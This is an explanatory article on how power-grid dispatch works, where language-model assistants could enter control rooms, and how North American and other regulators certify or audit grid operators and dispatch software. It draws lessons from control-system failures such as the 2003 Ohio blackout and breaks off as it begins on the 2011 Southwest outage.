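# What grid reliability regulators would require before certifying LLM-assisted dispatch

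## How a control room dispatches power, and where a language model could enter

Dispatch means deciding how much electricity each power plant produces now and in the next few minutes, and instructing the plants accordingly. The work is continuous because power lines store almost no energy, so generation has to match demand from second to second. Any mismatch moves the frequency of the whole grid away from its standard value, which is 60 hertz in North America and 50 in Europe. The organisation that runs a transmission grid is called a system operator, and its control room staff dispatch power using many pieces of specialised software. Since 2024, several research groups have proposed adding a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, to read system data, recommend actions or draft instructions.

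A wrong dispatch instruction can overload equipment and, in the worst case, black out a region, so laws in both North America and Europe govern grid reliability. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces mandatory standards, which in the United States need approval from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). The evidence such authorities would require before letting a model-based assistant influence dispatch depends on which part of the work it affects.

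### One five-minute cycle

PJM is the system operator for 13 US states and Washington, D.C. Its staff manage power for more than 67 million people over 88,000 miles of transmission line, according to PJM's *What Happens in the Control Room* (2026). They follow a new set of generator output targets every five minutes.

Each set begins with measurements of voltages, power flows and circuit breaker positions, which instruments in substations report to the energy management system (EMS), the control room's central software. Readings are 2 to 4 seconds apart, according to Jay Giri's 2023 magazine article on real-time grid management. They carry no time stamps, arrive with varying delays and contain errors of unknown size.

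The state estimator, an EMS program that typically runs every 10 to 30 seconds, turns these readings into one consistent estimate of voltages and flows. Because the readings overlap, the program can check them against each other. If one meter shows 100 megawatts (MW) flowing into a junction while two others show 60 MW and 45 MW flowing out, at least one is wrong, since a junction cannot store power. The program finds the voltages that best fit all the readings, usually giving more weight to the more accurate meters, and flags readings that fit badly. The same calculation estimates values for substations that have no meters. Every later step relies on this estimate, so an undetected error in it affects them all.

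Contingency analysis comes next. It starts from the estimate and runs a power-flow calculation for each failure on a prepared list, such as the loss of a particular line, transformer or generator. Each calculation works out voltages and line flows from a given pattern of generation and demand. The EMS ranks the results by severity, and control-room operators decide whether any of them calls for action now. Anderson, Kincic and colleagues (2024), at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, note that transmission operators and reliability coordinators, which oversee wider regions, have to run tools of this kind.

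The list is based on the N-1 rule, which requires a grid with N elements in service to stay within its limits after losing any one of them. A grid can therefore break the rule before anything has failed. For example, a line carrying three-quarters of its rated load breaks the rule if the failure of a neighbouring line would overload it.

Security-constrained economic dispatch (SCED) then calculates the cheapest set of generator outputs that stays within these limits. It covers only plants already running, since a separate program decides which ones to start and stop. Each run at PJM produces several solutions for different operating scenarios. Draft tariff language from PJM (2022) requires PJM to approve one for every five-minute target time, and allows the last approved solution to stay in force if SCED fails.

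The chosen outputs go to the power plants as targets. Demand keeps changing, so automatic generation control raises or lowers the output of selected generators every 4 to 10 seconds to hold the grid's frequency steady. Giri calls it the only closed-loop application in the EMS, meaning the only one that measures, decides and acts with no person in between. Control-room operators handle the rest. They direct plants to raise or lower output, open and close circuit breakers, coordinate with neighbouring grids and, in an emergency, disconnect customers.

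With many European system operators, market participants instead schedule their own plants, and the system operator adjusts the schedules to keep the grid balanced and relieve overloads. Both arrangements use the measurements, the state estimator and the N-1 rule.

### The dispatch problem as a formula

PJM's *SCED Overview* describes the calculation as an optimisation problem whose aim is the lowest total production cost. A simplified version fits in five lines:

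$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise}\quad & \sum_{g} c_g P_g \\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_{g} P_g = D \\
& P_g^{\min} \le P_g \le P_g^{\max} \quad \text{for every generator } g \\
& |F_\ell(P)| \le F_\ell^{\max} \quad \text{for every line } \ell \\
& |F_\ell^{k}(P)| \le E_\ell^{\max} \quad \text{for every line } \ell \text{ and contingency } k
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $P_g$ is the output of generator $g$, the quantity to decide, and $c_g$ is its cost per megawatt-hour. The first constraint, power balance, requires total output to equal total demand $D$, including losses. The next keeps every generator between its minimum and maximum output. $F_\ell(P)$ is the flow that outputs $P$ would send along line $\ell$, and it must not exceed the line's rating in either direction. The last constraint is the N-1 requirement, where $F_\ell^{k}(P)$ is the flow on the same line after failure $k$ and $E_\ell^{\max}$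 is the limit that then applies. This limit is often a little higher than the normal rating because equipment tolerates a short overload. Real versions add reserves and limits on ramp rates, which are how fast plants can change their output.

For example, suppose a city needs 300 MW. A distant plant sells power at $20 per megawatt-hour, and a plant inside the city sells it at $50. Two identical lines connect the distant plant to the city, and each can carry 200 MW. Taking all 300 MW from the distant plant costs $6,000 an hour and puts 150 MW on each line, well within its rating. But if one line fails, the other has to carry all 300 MW. To satisfy N-1, the distant plant can supply only 200 MW and the city plant must supply the other 100 MW, which raises the total to $9,000 an hour. The extra $3,000 protects against a failure that will probably not happen in that hour.

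A real grid has an enormous number of line-and-failure pairs, so the optimisation includes only those near their limits. *SCED Inputs and Outputs* (2011), from ERCOT, the system operator for most of Texas, lists the inputs for each such constraint. They include the overloaded element, its limit, its flow and its shift factors, which are the shares of an extra megawatt at each location that would pass through the element. In the example above, each line has a shift factor of one half, which becomes one when the other line fails. Each constraint also has a maximum shadow price, which caps what the software will spend to relieve one megawatt of overload. If relief would cost more than the cap, the software leaves the overload in the solution, so it applies the limits less strictly than the formula implies. ERCOT publishes a report of constraints that are "binding/violated".

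Real-time markets also simplify the physics. The full equations for alternating current (AC power flow) are nonlinear and hard to optimise quickly, so these markets use a linear approximation called DC power flow, which leaves out voltage problems. As Low (2022) explains in lecture slides, the system operator then tests the result with the AC equations and, if it breaks a limit, modifies the problem and solves it again. Using one program to propose a dispatch and another to check it has been ordinary practice since long before anyone suggested using a language model to make the proposal.

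### Why anyone wants a language model there

An optimiser already finds the cheapest dispatch quickly enough for each interval, so a language model would be useful mostly for the work around that calculation. In *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026) observe that the solver is fast, and that most of an expert's time on a grid study goes to preparing data, setting up cases, repeating runs and writing reports.

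A control room's energy management system has hundreds of display pages, and a single fault can set off alarms on many of them at once. Giri estimates that about 90 per cent of an operator's time is routine and uneventful, so operators get little practice at working out which fault caused a large set of alarms. A program that groups alarms and explains them in a sentence would help most at such moments, but a wrong explanation would also do the most harm then.

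Procedures are another burden on control-room operators. *eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) counts 1,926 pages in NERC's set of standards, and operators must also follow regional rules, market manuals and their utility's own instructions. Language models are well suited to finding the right passage in these documents, provided that the software retrieves the version in force.

Choi and colleagues also point to growing complexity. Wind and solar output varies with the weather, batteries both draw and supply power, and rooftop panels are largely invisible to the control room. They cite a rise in the most serious grade of energy emergency alert, from 6 in 2017 to 25 in 2023. Those alerts record electricity shortages, and the count alone is no evidence that better advice would have prevented them. ERCOT's white paper *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) recommends decision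 support for "critical moments" on grounds of speed, but its argument covers machine learning in general, not language models in particular.

### Language models, agents and physical limits

A language model is a program that generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates the probability of every possible next token, given the text so far, and picks from the likely ones. Training adjusts the model until these probabilities match a very large body of text, and later rounds teach it to follow instructions and keep to a required format. Rojas and colleagues stress that nothing in this training objective enforces line ratings or Kirchhoff's laws, which govern how current divides in a network.

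An agent is a language model that calls software tools in several steps to complete a task. Suppose a control-room operator wants to know whether the grid would survive the loss of a particular line. The agent fetches the current network and operating point, runs a power-flow program with that line removed, checks the resulting voltages and flows and, if one is out of range, calls an optimiser to look for a remedy. The tools do the physics calculations. The model selects which tool to call, provides the input, and reports the output. It can make a mistake in any of these steps even when every tool is correct.

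Rojas and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, a textbook problem about three electrical loads. Its tidy four-line answer had the correct active power, apparent power and power factor, but it gave the reactive power as 100 var, when its other figures imply about 154.7. The wrong line looked exactly like the right ones, so a reader could find the error only by redoing the calculation. That is a difficulty for a control room, although newer models make fewer errors of this sort.

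Requiring a strict command format does not solve the problem either. In the two-line example, "raise the distant plant to 300 MW" is a well-formed instruction. It saves money, lies within the plant's range and overloads nothing when it takes effect, but it leaves the city exposed to an overload if one line fails.

Chehade and Zhu (2026), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid*, measured this gap between valid form and physical feasibility. They studied public safety power shutoffs, in which a utility switches off lines to avoid starting wildfires. The model had to name up to three more lines to open to relieve the remaining grid. Software checked that each plan followed the prescribed grammar, opened only available lines and stayed within the three-line limit. A separate AC power-flow program then tried to solve the resulting network, a standard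 test grid with 118 nodes. With a version of GPT-4.1 mini that had not been fine-tuned, the calculation failed in half of the scenarios. A failed calculation often means that no stable operating point exists, though it does not prove that a blackout would occur. No control-room operator could rely on such a plan.

Fine-tuning (further training on solved examples) cut the failure rate to single digits. A simple neural network with no language ability, trained on the same examples, failed least often but made more of the very expensive choices. The summary that Chehade and Zhu gave the model helps explain the original result. It described which lines belonged together and which were out of service, but left out the grid's numerical parameters. Without them, the model could learn which kinds of plan tend to work but could not calculate whether a particular plan would.

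Designs for the control room therefore pair the model with a verifier, a separate program that calculates the effect of each proposed action and blocks any that would break a limit. In dispatch, the verifier would normally be power-flow software that tests the proposal on the grid in its current state and again under each listed contingency.

### Three places a model could enter

In the most limited role, a language model reads and explains data. It summarises alarms, finds the relevant procedure or describes the output of a contingency analysis, and the control-room operator decides what to do. In a larger role, the model proposes an action, such as changing a plant's output or opening a line, which takes effect only if a person approves it. In the largest role, the model issues commands itself within preset limits, such as raising or lowering a battery's output by no more than 20 MW. A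 2024 NERC white paper on artificial intelligence in real-time operations uses three corresponding modes: decision support, co-pilot and active control.

The technical difference is which tools the model can call. Rojas and colleagues separate read tools, which fetch or compute information, from write tools, which change something outside the model by sending a control command, updating a schedule or submitting a market bid. An assistant that explains data needs only read tools. So does one that proposes actions, if the control-room operator carries out the approved action by hand. If pressing "approve" sends the command directly, one person's attention is the barrier between the model's text and physical equipment.

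Even an assistant with read-only tools can influence dispatch. Rojas and colleagues warn that an agent may misreport a value or omit a violation after a successful solver run. If a summary leaves out an overload, a control-room operator may keep a plant's output unchanged when it should be reduced, which has the same effect on the grid as following a recommendation to do nothing. A regulator who classified systems only by whether they can send commands would miss this risk.

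The existing cycle has precedents for the two larger roles. PJM's duty to approve a dispatch solution resembles the co-pilot arrangement. Automatic generation control, which has acted without human approval for decades, is a weaker precedent for active control. It applies a fixed rule to a few measured quantities, so engineers can work out in advance what it will do for any combination of them, whereas a language model accepts free text and can respond differently to two descriptions of the same situation.

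### Two early designs

eGridGPT and GAIA, both from 2024, were among the first attempts to build such assistants. The underlying models are now far out of date, but the designs set the pattern for later work.

In May 2024, Choi and colleagues at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory published eGridGPT, a plan for a control-room co-pilot that works in eleven steps. The operator types a question while live data arrive from the energy management system, the state estimator and contingency analysis. The model drafts suggestions, which stay hidden until a digital twin, a simulated copy of the grid, has tested them. The operator can then add complications, such as a communications equipment failure, and the simulation runs again. A further filter removes any suggestion that would cause serious disruption, and the operator chooses among the rest. Choi and colleagues kept the final decision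 with a person because eGridGPT "is not legally accountable" and cannot carry out its own suggestions.

The experiment in the report tested a much narrower task: matching equipment names in the EMS to those in the models that engineers use for long-term planning. The names often differ, and matching them by hand takes weeks. Mistral 7B, a small open model, produced a set of matches within a minute, and a simulation built on them closely followed one built on the state estimator's data. The matching is useful office work, but the experiment offers no evidence about the quality of dispatch advice because it didn't apply the eleven steps to an operating decision.

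In *GAIA* (2024), Cheng, Zhao and colleagues trained a model on dispatch itself by fine-tuning LLaMA2, an open model from Meta, on 160,000 examples. Dispatch problems made up 85 per cent of the examples and came from simulations of standard test grids with 14 to 118 nodes. They covered adjusting generator output, judging whether a switching action was safe, and black start, the sequence for restoring a grid after a total collapse. For the switching problems, the simulator disconnected a heavily loaded line and labelled the action safe if an optimisation program could still find a solution. This standard is weaker than N-1, which also requires the altered grid to withstand the next failure.

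GPT-4 graded the answers, including its own. On dispatch questions, the largest version of GAIA scored 5.859 for factuality, slightly above the LLaMA2 model it was built from (5.556) and well below GPT-4 (7.419). It also received the highest safety score, 9.750, which Cheng and colleagues present as a main strength. That is hard to accept, because the smallest LLaMA2 model had the lowest factuality score, 4.575, and still scored 9.736 for safety, higher than GPT-4. The safety score therefore probably reflects cautious wording, and it cannot replace a power-flow calculation.

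Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) have since proposed, in *Large Language Model-based power dispatch agent*, an agent with separate modules for perception, planning, memory, reflection and action, instead of a single model trained to produce the answer. The eGridGPT project has since turned to a more modest role. In *Control Room of the Future*, Choi (2026) presented an alarm-analysis tool that runs on computers at the utility's own site. He listed the remaining obstacles to AI in grid operation: a grid obeys physical laws, not probabilities; extreme events may resemble nothing in the training data; confidentiality agreements block access to the operating records a model would need for training; and utilities bound by NERC's cybersecurity standards will not use the cloud.

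## Who approves control-room software today

Neither FERC nor NERC approves control-room software as a product, so a vendor cannot get an energy management system, a dispatch optimiser or a language model certified by either body. NERC certifies the organisations that run the grid, under Section 500 of its Rules of Procedure and the manual in Appendix 5A. A separate NERC programme issues credentials to individual control-room operators. In North America, "certifying LLM-assisted dispatch" can therefore only mean examining the organisation that wants to use it.

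A few other countries do require independent audits of dispatch software. New Zealand has the clearest rule, and its auditors' methods give some idea of how a language model would be audited.

### The division of work

NERC's authority in the United States comes from section 215 of the Federal Power Act, under which FERC certified it for the role. Once FERC approves a standard, NERC can enforce it under FERC's oversight, or FERC can enforce it independently (FERC, 2026). NERC delegates most inspection work to six regional entities, including ReliabilityFirst, which covers roughly New Jersey to Michigan, and the Midwest Reliability Organization (MRO), which covers much of the middle of the continent.

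The system operator buys, configures and tests its own software and is responsible for what happens when its staff use it. NERC's standards bind companies that own, operate or use the high-voltage grid. They do not bind suppliers of energy management systems or language models, so an auditor who wants a supplier's test results has to get them through the system operator.

NERC's *Proposed Revisions to Rules of Procedure* (2026) would add two kinds of company to the list of those that must register, the Computational Load Owner and the Computational Load Operator. NERC took comments on the revised text until 18 September 2026. Both categories concern large computing sites as consumers of electricity, so an AI company could have to register because of the power its data centres draw, but it would not have to register for selling a model to a control room.

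FERC has a second source of authority over dispatch because it approves the tariffs that set the rules of most US wholesale electricity markets. If a model took over PJM's duty to approve each dispatch solution, PJM might have to ask FERC to accept new tariff wording, and FERC could attach conditions. FERC has no comparable power over ERCOT's market, which Texas regulates.

### How NERC certifies an organisation

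MRO's *Organization Certification* lists three kinds of organisation that need certification: transmission operators, reliability coordinators and balancing authorities. Balancing authorities match generation to demand in an area. One organisation can hold several of these roles, and PJM holds all three.

An applicant first applies to the regional entity, which checks that the application is complete and agrees a timetable. The regional entity then assembles a review team from its own staff, NERC and other organisations that already do the job the applicant wants to do. The team sends questionnaires and collects evidence, including operating procedures, staffing plans, training records, agreements with neighbouring grids and descriptions of the control room's tools. It visits the control centre, interviews operators and watches them use the software, then writes a report with a recommendation.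 The regional entity uses the report to make its decision, which NERC has to approve. An applicant who is turned down can appeal.

The team reviews software as part of what an organisation needs to do its job. ReliabilityFirst's *Certification Reviews* (2021), a set of slides for utilities, lists what reviewers look at when a certified organisation changes something important. Reviewers walk through changes to the physical and electronic security boundaries, check data links with neighbours and examine the tools operators use to understand what the grid is doing (situational awareness). They ask for a demonstration of any energy management system (EMS) functions and screens that may have changed, and they look at operator training if the change affects operators' work.

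A language model could do well in such a demonstration and still be unreliable. If it summarises alarms correctly 97 times in 100, a review team that watched it handle five sets of alarms would see no mistake about 86 per cent of the time. A demonstration can also miss faults in conventional software, but that software's screens usually behave the same way whenever they receive the same data, so five successes are stronger evidence that a sixth attempt will succeed.

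### Which changes bring the reviewers back

ReliabilityFirst's *Certification Annual Reminder to RF Entities 2025* (2025) includes EMS modifications among the changes that can lead to a new review. The modification has to be one that the organisation expects to "materially affect" either its cybersecurity perimeters or the control-room operators' situational-awareness tools, functionality or machine interfaces. An assistant would therefore have to pass two tests to count. It must modify the EMS, and the effect must be material. Four possible designs give different results:

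| Design | Does it modify the EMS? | Would it trigger a review? |
|---|---|---|
| Answers questions about procedures on an office computer, with no grid data | No | Almost certainly not |
| Summarises alarms on a separate screen, using a copy of EMS data | Arguable | Unclear |
| Summarises alarms within the EMS display | Yes | Probably, because it changes a situational-awareness tool |
| Drafts commands that the EMS sends when an operator clicks "approve" | Yes | Very probably, because it changes how operators control equipment |

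The separate screen is the difficult case and a likely first step for a cautious utility. A literal reading of the trigger would let a system operator avoid review by putting the model next to the EMS instead of inside it, even though control-room staff would read the same summary and might make the same mistake. A regional entity could reply that the new data feed modifies the EMS or crosses a security perimeter. It could also point to the purpose of these reviews. MRO's *Review of Conditions* explains that after a change of territory, for example, reviewers verify that an organisation has the tools, training and security to operate reliably.

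Past practice offers little guidance on LLM assistants. MRO most often conducts a review when an organisation replaces its whole EMS, relocates a control centre or changes the territory it operates. These are all large projects that are hard to overlook, whereas a utility might add an assistant in a routine software update.

Telling the regional entity about a change does not always lead to a review. MRO's webinar *Understanding Certification Reviews* (2025) separated material changes that organisations must report from those that may also need a review, and put EMS modification in the first group. ReliabilityFirst addresses its reminder both to utilities that know a change counts and to those that are unsure. A system operator planning to install an assistant can ask early with little effort.

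A language model could also come up in a review that began for another reason. ReliabilityFirst's *RF Certification Notification and Preliminary Questionnaire* (2026) requires an organisation that is changing its territory to state whether the change will modify the EMS tools and applications that operators use for situational awareness. The answer might mention a language model, but only if it was installed as part of that change.

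Later updates are harder to catch. Suppose reviewers accept an alarm assistant, and six months later its supplier replaces the underlying model. The screens and the rest of the EMS are unchanged, but every summary may now be different. The system operator is the first to judge whether this is a material modification, because the trigger depends on the effects it expects. If it expects none, it has no obvious reason to tell anyone.

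### Compliance after the software is in use

Certification tests whether an organisation can run its part of the grid. After that, every system operator is monitored for compliance with NERC's standards, whether or not a new tool has triggered a review.

Regional entities normally audit the three certified kinds of organisation every three years, and can spot-check or investigate them in between. Organisations also report their own violations. For each standard, auditors use a Reliability Standard Audit Worksheet, which lists the requirements and the kinds of evidence that would show compliance, such as logs, voice recordings and training records. NERC keeps adding worksheets, and ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter May 2026* (2026) announced five for standards taking effect on 1 October 2026, along with a new edition of the auditors' checklist.

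If auditors confirm a violation, the organisation has to correct it and take steps to prevent another, which NERC calls mitigation. It may also have to pay a penalty. Federal law allows penalties of more than $1 million per violation per day, although most are far smaller. FERC can review any penalty that NERC imposes.

If an assistant leaves an overload out of its summary and a control-room operator therefore lets a line stay above its limit for too long, the system operator is responsible for the violation, regardless of what the model did. In its mitigation plan, the system operator might propose retraining staff, moving the overload list back to the top of the display or removing the assistant. The auditor does not have to decide whether the model is good enough for dispatch in general. This keeps responsibility clear and lets utilities adopt new tools without waiting for a regulator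 to understand them. But the regulator may not learn of a weakness until it has caused a violation.

ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter March 2026* (2026) reported that NERC and the regional entities also updated their 2026 monitoring plan to focus more on communication protocols and on issuing operating instructions, a task that a language model might take on. If a model drafts the instruction that an operator reads to a power plant, an auditor who finds it unclear or mistaken has good reason to ask where the wording came from.

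### New Zealand's audits of dispatch software

In New Zealand, the system operator, Transpower, may not use dispatch software without an independent auditor's report to the regulator, unless the regulator has agreed that no audit is necessary. Part 3 of the Electricity Authority's *Electricity Industry Participation Code 2010* (2010) sets this rule. Transpower has to pay for the auditor, whom the regulator must approve. The auditor must examine the software before its first use, once a year after that, and before any change to the software or its specification goes into use. The report covers whether the software performs as specified, including its "likely future performance".

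The rule applies only to programs that Transpower's contract with the regulator requires it to use, and the contract narrows it further. The Electricity Authority's *System operator Annotated MOSP agreement*, in a version with amendments from December 2020, limited the audits to "auditable software", which at the start of the contract meant two programs. SPD (Scheduling, Pricing and Dispatch) calculates generator outputs and prices, and the Reserve Management Tool calculates how much spare capacity the grid needs in case a large plant fails. In its *Review of System Operator Performance 1 July 2022 to 30 June 2023*, the regulator noted that most of the system operator's software fell outside the category.

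A language model that explained SPD's results would probably have fallen outside it too. Under those terms the regulator could ask to add a program, and Transpower could not unreasonably refuse. But if Transpower was already using the program, the first audit was due within six months of the parties agreeing on a specification, rather than before first use. An assistant could have influenced dispatch for some time before an independent auditor tested it.

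The whole method depends on the specification. Transpower's *Software specifications* describes the one for SPD as a mathematical description of the program, much like a longer version of the five-line dispatch problem. The specification defines the correct result for any valid inputs, so an auditor can check the program's results against it.

The regulator uses its own copy of the dispatch software, called vSPD, for analysis. Robinson Bowmaker Paul's *vSPD audit opinion* (2019) describes how vSPD was compared with Transpower's SPD. The consultants supplied input files and the results SPD had produced from them. The regulator's staff ran the same cases through vSPD, and the consultants checked the testing process and compared the outputs. vSPD passed all the tests, and the consultants certified that version 3.0.4 complied with version 11.2 of the specification "in all material respects".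 They listed what they had not examined, including the handling of disconnected parts of the network and a recent change for intermittent generation.

In several cases the two programs gave different answers and still passed, because the dispatch problem had more than one best solution. For example, if two plants can each supply up to 200 MW at $20 per megawatt-hour and demand is 300 MW, taking 200 MW from either plant and 100 MW from the other costs $6,000 an hour. In those cases, the consultants examined the inputs and outputs to confirm that the alternative was equally good.

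### Australia, Ireland and the United States

Clause 3.13.10 of Australia's National Electricity Rules calls for a yearly audit of the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which runs the electricity market in the country's east and south. AEMO's *Market audit reports* lists one for each financial year from 2016–17 to 2024–25. These audits mainly examine how AEMO manages its processes. The 2023–24 audit, PwC's *Independent assurance report*, covered scheduling, dispatch and software management, but the auditors did not rerun the dispatch engine's calculations or certify the engine. They checked that AEMO had procedures for obtaining certificates from separate specialists where appropriate, and accepted no responsibility for those specialists' work. The audit excluded real-time control systems.

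PwC gave limited assurance, which means its staff asked questions, read policies and tested small samples, then reported whether they had noticed any serious failure to comply. The report contained 27 new or unresolved findings, none rated high or critical. PwC qualified its conclusion because AEMO did not consistently follow its own rules on who could access its computer systems. A similar weakness could matter a good deal with a language model, since anyone able to edit the model's standing instructions can alter its advice without changing the dispatch engine.

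Western Australia has a separate market and once had closer checks. A consultant certified the software for new markets that opened on 1 July 2012, according to AEMO's *Compliance and audit*. The market rules also required the operator to keep each version in a state that could reproduce its results for at least a year after its last use. PA Consulting Group's *Audit Report 2* (2015) gave reasonable assurance, a higher standard than PwC's, that the software followed the rules. The auditors traced every rule and system change since the previous audit and checked that each had been certified. PA Consulting had itself certified the software, one release at a time, so it was partly auditing its own work. The following year's audit, PA Consulting Group's *Audit Report 2* (2016), again covered both the market software and the processes for managing it.

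The annual audit in Western Australia has since narrowed. The state's economic regulator, ERA, notes in its *Report to Minister for Energy on AEMO compliance 2024-25* that it does not recalculate the dispatch engine's results or certify the engine.

Their licences require Ireland's two system operators, EirGrid and SONI, to commission an audit of scheduling and dispatch. The most recent one, Deloitte's *Scheduling and Dispatch Audit* (2026), covers 2024 and is dated 9 March 2026. A faulty assistant introduced in January 2024 could therefore have been in use for more than two years before the audit report appeared.

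The United States has no national rule like New Zealand's, but some system operators have arranged audits themselves. During the 2010s, ISO New England had PA Consulting test its market software against the market rules about every two years, and sooner after a major change. Several US operators also commission yearly audits of the controls around their settlement systems, which calculate what each company owes. Those audits are mostly about money and would reveal little about advice given in a control room.

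### Auditing a program that can give different answers

A language model usually chooses tokens partly at random, so the same alarms can produce different summaries on different runs. The New Zealand audit accepted different answers only because the auditors could show that they were equally good. Auditors can do the same for a model's proposed dispatch, since software can calculate its cost and check it against every limit. No equivalent calculation exists for summaries, which may differ only in style or in whether they mention an important overload.

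An auditor normally runs each test case on conventional software once, but would need to run each case many times on an LLM. If a model gives an unsafe answer to a case once in 100 runs, a single run will miss the fault 99 per cent of the time, and even 100 runs will miss it about 37 per cent of the time. The auditor would also need an agreed maximum failure rate. New Zealand's Code requires only that software perform according to its specification, and sets no such rate.

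Engineers can remove most of the variation by making the model always choose the most probable token. That would make past results easier to reproduce, as Western Australia's rules required, if the operator kept the old model and all its inputs. It would also help with a separate set of audits in Transpower's contract, which check whether Transpower's processes give "consistent and repeatable results". But a model can still make the same mistake every time, or answer one description of a situation correctly and a slightly different description wrongly. SPD's specification defines the right answer for the auditor in both cases, but nobody has written a comparable specification for advice in ordinary language.

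Frequent changes would add to the auditing work, because the Code requires an audit of every software change before use unless the regulator waives it. SPD's specification has gone from version 8.3 in 2012 to 16.0 now. Replacing a language model is clearly a software change. Adding a sentence to its standing instructions probably is too, because it can alter every answer. It is less clear whether a new edition of an operating manual that the model uses would count. For SPD, that would be new input data and need no audit, but for a language model it may work like a new instruction.

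These difficulties are much smaller for a verifier. Power-flow software has equations, limits and a list of failures to test, so an auditor can work out the correct result for each case and compare it with the software's output. Auditors could apply the New Zealand method to the verifier almost unchanged, but it would not show whether the model's explanations were accurate or its proposals sensible.

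### Three routes to approval

A North American system operator seeking approval for an LLM assistant today could begin with an organisation review. The operator would notify its regional entity, describe the change and show experienced reviewers the new screens, training and security arrangements. This process suits an assistant built into the energy management system (EMS), but the reviewers would judge the organisation without measuring the model's error rate.

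Compliance with NERC's standards is mandatory but doesn't require advance permission, so the system operator would have to decide for itself which requirements the assistant affects and keep evidence that its staff met each one while using it.

The third route is an independent software audit. No NERC standard requires one, but a system operator could commission one, and FERC might ask for one if the change needed a new tariff. Someone would first have to write a specification of what the assistant may do, what it must never leave out and how often it may be wrong. There is a good case for completing the audit before approaching the regional entity, because it would give reviewers test results as well as a demonstration.

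## Control-system failures that shaped the rules

NERC's reliability standards became mandatory because of a blackout that began in Ohio in August 2003, after a control room's alarm software failed and no one noticed. Failures in the US Southwest in 2011 and Australia in 2021 had different technical causes. Regulators assessing a language model for the control room could reasonably ask how the model would have behaved in each case.

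### Ohio, 14 August 2003

The 2003 blackout affected an area of eight US states and Ontario with about 50 million people, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and estimates of the total US cost range from $4 billion to $10 billion. The trouble started at FirstEnergy, the utility that ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron. Its reliability coordinator, MISO, was supposed to spot dangers that the utility might miss. Both organisations lost the use of important software that afternoon, for unrelated reasons.

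The first problems were at MISO. At about 12:15 its state estimator produced a result with too large an error because it still treated an out-of-service line as in service. An analyst corrected the line's status and had good results again by 13:07. While looking for the fault, he had switched off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes, and he forgot to switch it back on before going to lunch. Staff discovered the mistake at about 14:40, but by then another line had failed, and its status did not reach the estimator automatically either. A MISO operator wrongly told an engineer that this line was in service, which added another 20 minutes to the delay. Contingency analysis, which needs the estimator's results, did not work again until 15:41.

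At FirstEnergy, the alarm program stalled shortly after 14:14 while processing an event. New data piled up behind that event and overflowed the memory set aside for them. The rest of the energy management system (EMS) mostly kept collecting correct measurements and sending them to neighbouring control rooms. But FirstEnergy's operators received no more alarms, and their screens looked normal because the EMS had no alarm for a failure of the alarm program itself.

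When the main alarm server failed at 14:41, the stalled alarm program moved to the standby server in its stalled state, and that server failed 13 minutes later. With both servers down, screens that normally refreshed every 1 to 3 seconds took up to 59 seconds. The failures automatically paged the IT staff, who restarted the main server at 15:08. Diagnostics showed every expected process running, so they thought they had fixed the problem. The alarm program was still frozen, but they did not check with the control room, where nobody yet knew that the alarms had stopped.

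FirstEnergy had meanwhile lost a 597 MW generating unit at 13:31 and was importing about a fifth of its power. Three major transmission lines then failed within 36 minutes, each after touching an overgrown tree. The first failed at 15:05 while carrying only 44 per cent of its rated load. The task force's simulations showed that the grid stopped meeting the N-1 rule when this line failed. FirstEnergy then had 30 minutes to restore a safe margin, but its operators did not know that the line was out, and the company did not routinely run contingency analysis after such a loss.

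They did have warnings by telephone, but anyone who trusted the alarm screen could reasonably explain them away. AEP, a neighbouring utility, called at 14:32 about a brief trip on a line the two companies shared. It called again at 15:19, and FirstEnergy's operator replied that he had received no alarms and saw no problem. AEP's staff then treated their own recorded evidence as a "fluke". From 15:35, power plants began reporting voltage spikes, and one FirstEnergy operator thought the cause might be "somebody else's problem". Ten minutes later, a tree-trimming crew reported a fault it had just seen but named the wrong line, one the operator could see was carrying power. As late as 15:56, FirstEnergy's staff thought that AEP "must have lost some major stuff".

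At 15:42 an operator finally told the IT staff that nothing seemed to be updating. They discussed a complete restart of the EMS but decided against it, because it would have left the control room with even less information while the grid was in danger. Smaller lines overloaded and failed one after another. At 16:05:57 another major line tripped, and within about six minutes the blackout had spread across the Northeast. The task force calculated that disconnecting 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before that line tripped could have prevented the blackout. FirstEnergy's operators had the authority to do this but didn't know they needed to.

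### What changed after 2003

The task force's first demand was mandatory reliability rules with substantial penalties, since compliance with NERC's rules was then voluntary. Congress created the legal basis in 2005 by adding section 215 to the Federal Power Act, and FERC approved the first mandatory standards in 2007. Writing good standards took longer. NYSRC (2006), New York's state reliability council, reported that FERC was still concerned about standards with deficiencies that the blackout investigation had identified.

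In February 2004, NERC ordered at least five days a year of emergency training and drills for everyone responsible for real-time operation. FirstEnergy's operators had learned mostly on the job and had never practised for a major disturbance on a simulator. The task force also wanted IT staff to learn what information operators need, so that the IT staff would know what to check after restarting a server.

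The most direct response to FirstEnergy's stalled alarms is NERC's standard TOP-010, which did not take effect until 2018. It requires a monitor that warns operators when the alarm program fails.

The task force also recommended that FERC, the US Department of Homeland Security and the Canadian authorities require yearly independent testing and certification of every EMS and SCADA system. SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) is the part of a control system that gathers measurements and sends commands. If regulators had adopted this recommendation, a language model built into an EMS would now be independently tested and certified every year.

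NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) rejects "the alarm processor failed" as an explanation and traces the causes to the decisions and inaction of people and organisations, which is a reason to examine organisations instead of software. But this approach works best when an organisation can find out how its software fails. FirstEnergy's alarm program had stopped before, but the company had not seen this particular failure.

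### The US Southwest, 8 September 2011

Eight years later, an 11-minute disturbance cut off power to about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, southern California and Baja California, including all of San Diego. FERC and NERC (2012) found that some of the software needed to foresee the disturbance had been working, but nobody was looking at the results.

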